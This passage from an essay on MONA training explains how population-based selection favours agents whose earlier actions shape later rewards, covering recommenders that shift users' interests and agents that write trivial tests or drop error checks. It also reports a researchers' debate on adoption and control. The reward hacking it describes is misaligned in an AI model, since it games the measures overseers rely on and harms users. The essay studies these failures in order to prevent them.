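Short-sighted training can also fail because of how a developer chooses between agents. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied *population-based training*, which trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' settings. Even if each learner optimises only for its present reward, this selection favours learners whose earlier actions made later rewards easier to get.

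In one test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting increases its reward in the present round but reduces it in the next, so a learner that counts only the present reward should always defect. Basic learning methods passed tests of this kind, but adding population-based training often made learners fail by pursuing the long-term reward. *Q-learning*, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also failed in some cases. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but these failures show that a developer can't guarantee short-sighted behaviour just by setting the discount factor to 0.

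The effect also appeared in a news recommendation simulation, where recommenders had to predict users' clicks. With population-based training, the recommenders changed users' interests earlier, faster and by a larger amount.

The same could happen with MONA. In the earlier invented example, MONA trains agents to write thorough tests, even though trivial tests lead to a higher total score. Suppose the developer trains ten agents and one still writes trivial tests. That agent will have the highest total score, so the developer will release it if they choose by total score.

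Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions. This worked in their simple tests but not in the news simulation. A developer using MONA could instead compare agents on reliable tests not used in training. Choosing once among a few finished agents creates much less selection pressure than population-based training, although developers make many such choices when they adjust a training run.

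### Whether the agents would be capable enough

Byrnes doubts that a powerful AI trained this way could do anything significant. He imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. This might be an excellent step, but a supervisor would need to know a lot about the design and metallurgy to see why.

The training doesn't reward the AI for finishing the aeroplane, so the supervisor has to do more than find the question reasonable. They also have to score it above thousands of similar questions that would achieve nothing. Byrnes expects the problem to be worst for steps that gather information, because their value is often hard to explain. Supervisors might have to repeat much of the project themselves to judge these steps properly.

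Shah was more optimistic about simpler tasks. Suppose an agent is booking a restaurant table and a careless overseer approves a click on "Menu". At the next step, the overseer can see the mistake and approve going back, then approve a click on "Book". The agent wastes some time but still books the table. Shah also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each action and combining perhaps a hundred clicks into one step. Showing the immediate result is compatible with the control-incentive theorem, but larger steps would leave more room for single-step hacks.

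For everyday computer tasks, Shah's answer is convincing. The web agents in PRO-CUA improved considerably by learning from judgements of clicks that were never executed. The aeroplane example is harder to answer, and no published experiment has tested MONA on anything similar. In Heath's grid experiment, an agent trained on a learned overseer's approval was cautious and mostly failed, but the training was too short to settle the question.

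### Who would pay for a problem they cannot see

Even if MONA works, companies may have no reason to adopt it. Shah discussed this with two other AI safety researchers, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, in comments on *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to 21 areas of safety research that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wanted to fund. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah regretted that the guide had so little on training AI systems to do what their developers intend, and suggested more work on making MONA competitive.

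Roger doubted that such work would help, though with low confidence. He argued that if a training method makes AI systems more useful, companies will adopt it without encouragement from safety researchers. If it makes them less useful, companies will want strong evidence that it reduces risk, and a hack that nobody can see doesn't provide that evidence. He didn't expect invisible long-term hacks in the typical systems that companies would use to speed up safety research. He would rather put the effort into using weaker models where possible, or into controls that limit what a model can do.

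Shah replied that the benefit of fixing a problem can be measured even when the problem itself goes unseen. Suppose ordinary training teaches a coding agent to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. When a program later fails, the company blames the difficulty of anticipating everything. If the company also trains an agent with MONA, it may find that this agent's code has fewer bugs, even if nobody works out what the first agent was doing wrong.

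Roger found this plausible. He added that companies would probably fix such failures one at a time without seeing their common cause, so a realistic demonstration of MONA might persuade them to try it. Xiaomi's handling of its coding agents fits that prediction, since its report describes several separate fixes but no shortening of the horizon.

Shah thought companies could use MONA almost immediately, because his team had found it about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. He said the difficult part, and by far the biggest open question, was how to give approval that makes an agent perform well. He warned that a company would get poor results if it waited until it needed MONA to try it, and that earlier practice would help a great deal. Greenblatt thought MONA would obviously prevent multi-step hacks, but expected it to perform too poorly to be the best use of a safety budget.

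The three disagreed less than this suggests. Shah was not asking anyone to use MONA yet, and Roger said he would reconsider if its drawbacks were tiny or if there were decent evidence that it prevented invisible hacks with catastrophic consequences. The experiment in Shah's example would help settle both points. A company would have to train two agents on the same realistic work, one of them with MONA, and then track bugs for months.

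Roger also suggested that companies disclose enough about their training methods for outsiders to recognise failures caused by long horizons. Shah thought this would need a drastic increase in transparency, which would conflict with security and commercial interests.

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have said publicly that it trains its agents with MONA. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, asked in early 2025 why companies weren't already using it if it worked. Shah declined to speculate because he worked for one of the companies.

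Companies also don't usually publish how many later steps count when training adjusts an action. Published methods commonly reward the whole trajectory, so the horizon is often as long as the task. If a coding agent makes 300 tool calls and gets one reward at the end, training can credit the first call with a result that came 299 calls later.

### Choosing a horizon for a task

The quality of the outcome measure matters most, because a long horizon is dangerous only if the reward can favour something the developer doesn't want. The possible harm per step determines how serious a mistake would be. The horizons below are rough suggestions based on the arguments above, and nobody has tested them on these tasks.

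| Task | Quality of the outcome measure | Possible harm per step | Suggested horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Go | Exact | None | The whole game |
| Repairing bugs in a sandbox | Good, if the tests are reliable and the agent cannot find the answers | Low | The whole task, with regular checks for hacks |
| Managing a data centre within fixed safety limits | Good for energy use, weaker for wear on equipment | Moderate | A few steps, plus approval |
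| Writing a program and the tests that grade it | Poor, because the agent influences the measure | Low in a sandbox | One step, plus approval |
| Deciding on loans while a monitor checks for bias | Poor, because past decisions may be biased | High for the applicant | One step, plus approval that ignores the final decision |
| Earning money online | Exact for profit, but blind to harm | Very high | One small step, plus approval and a review before each action runs |
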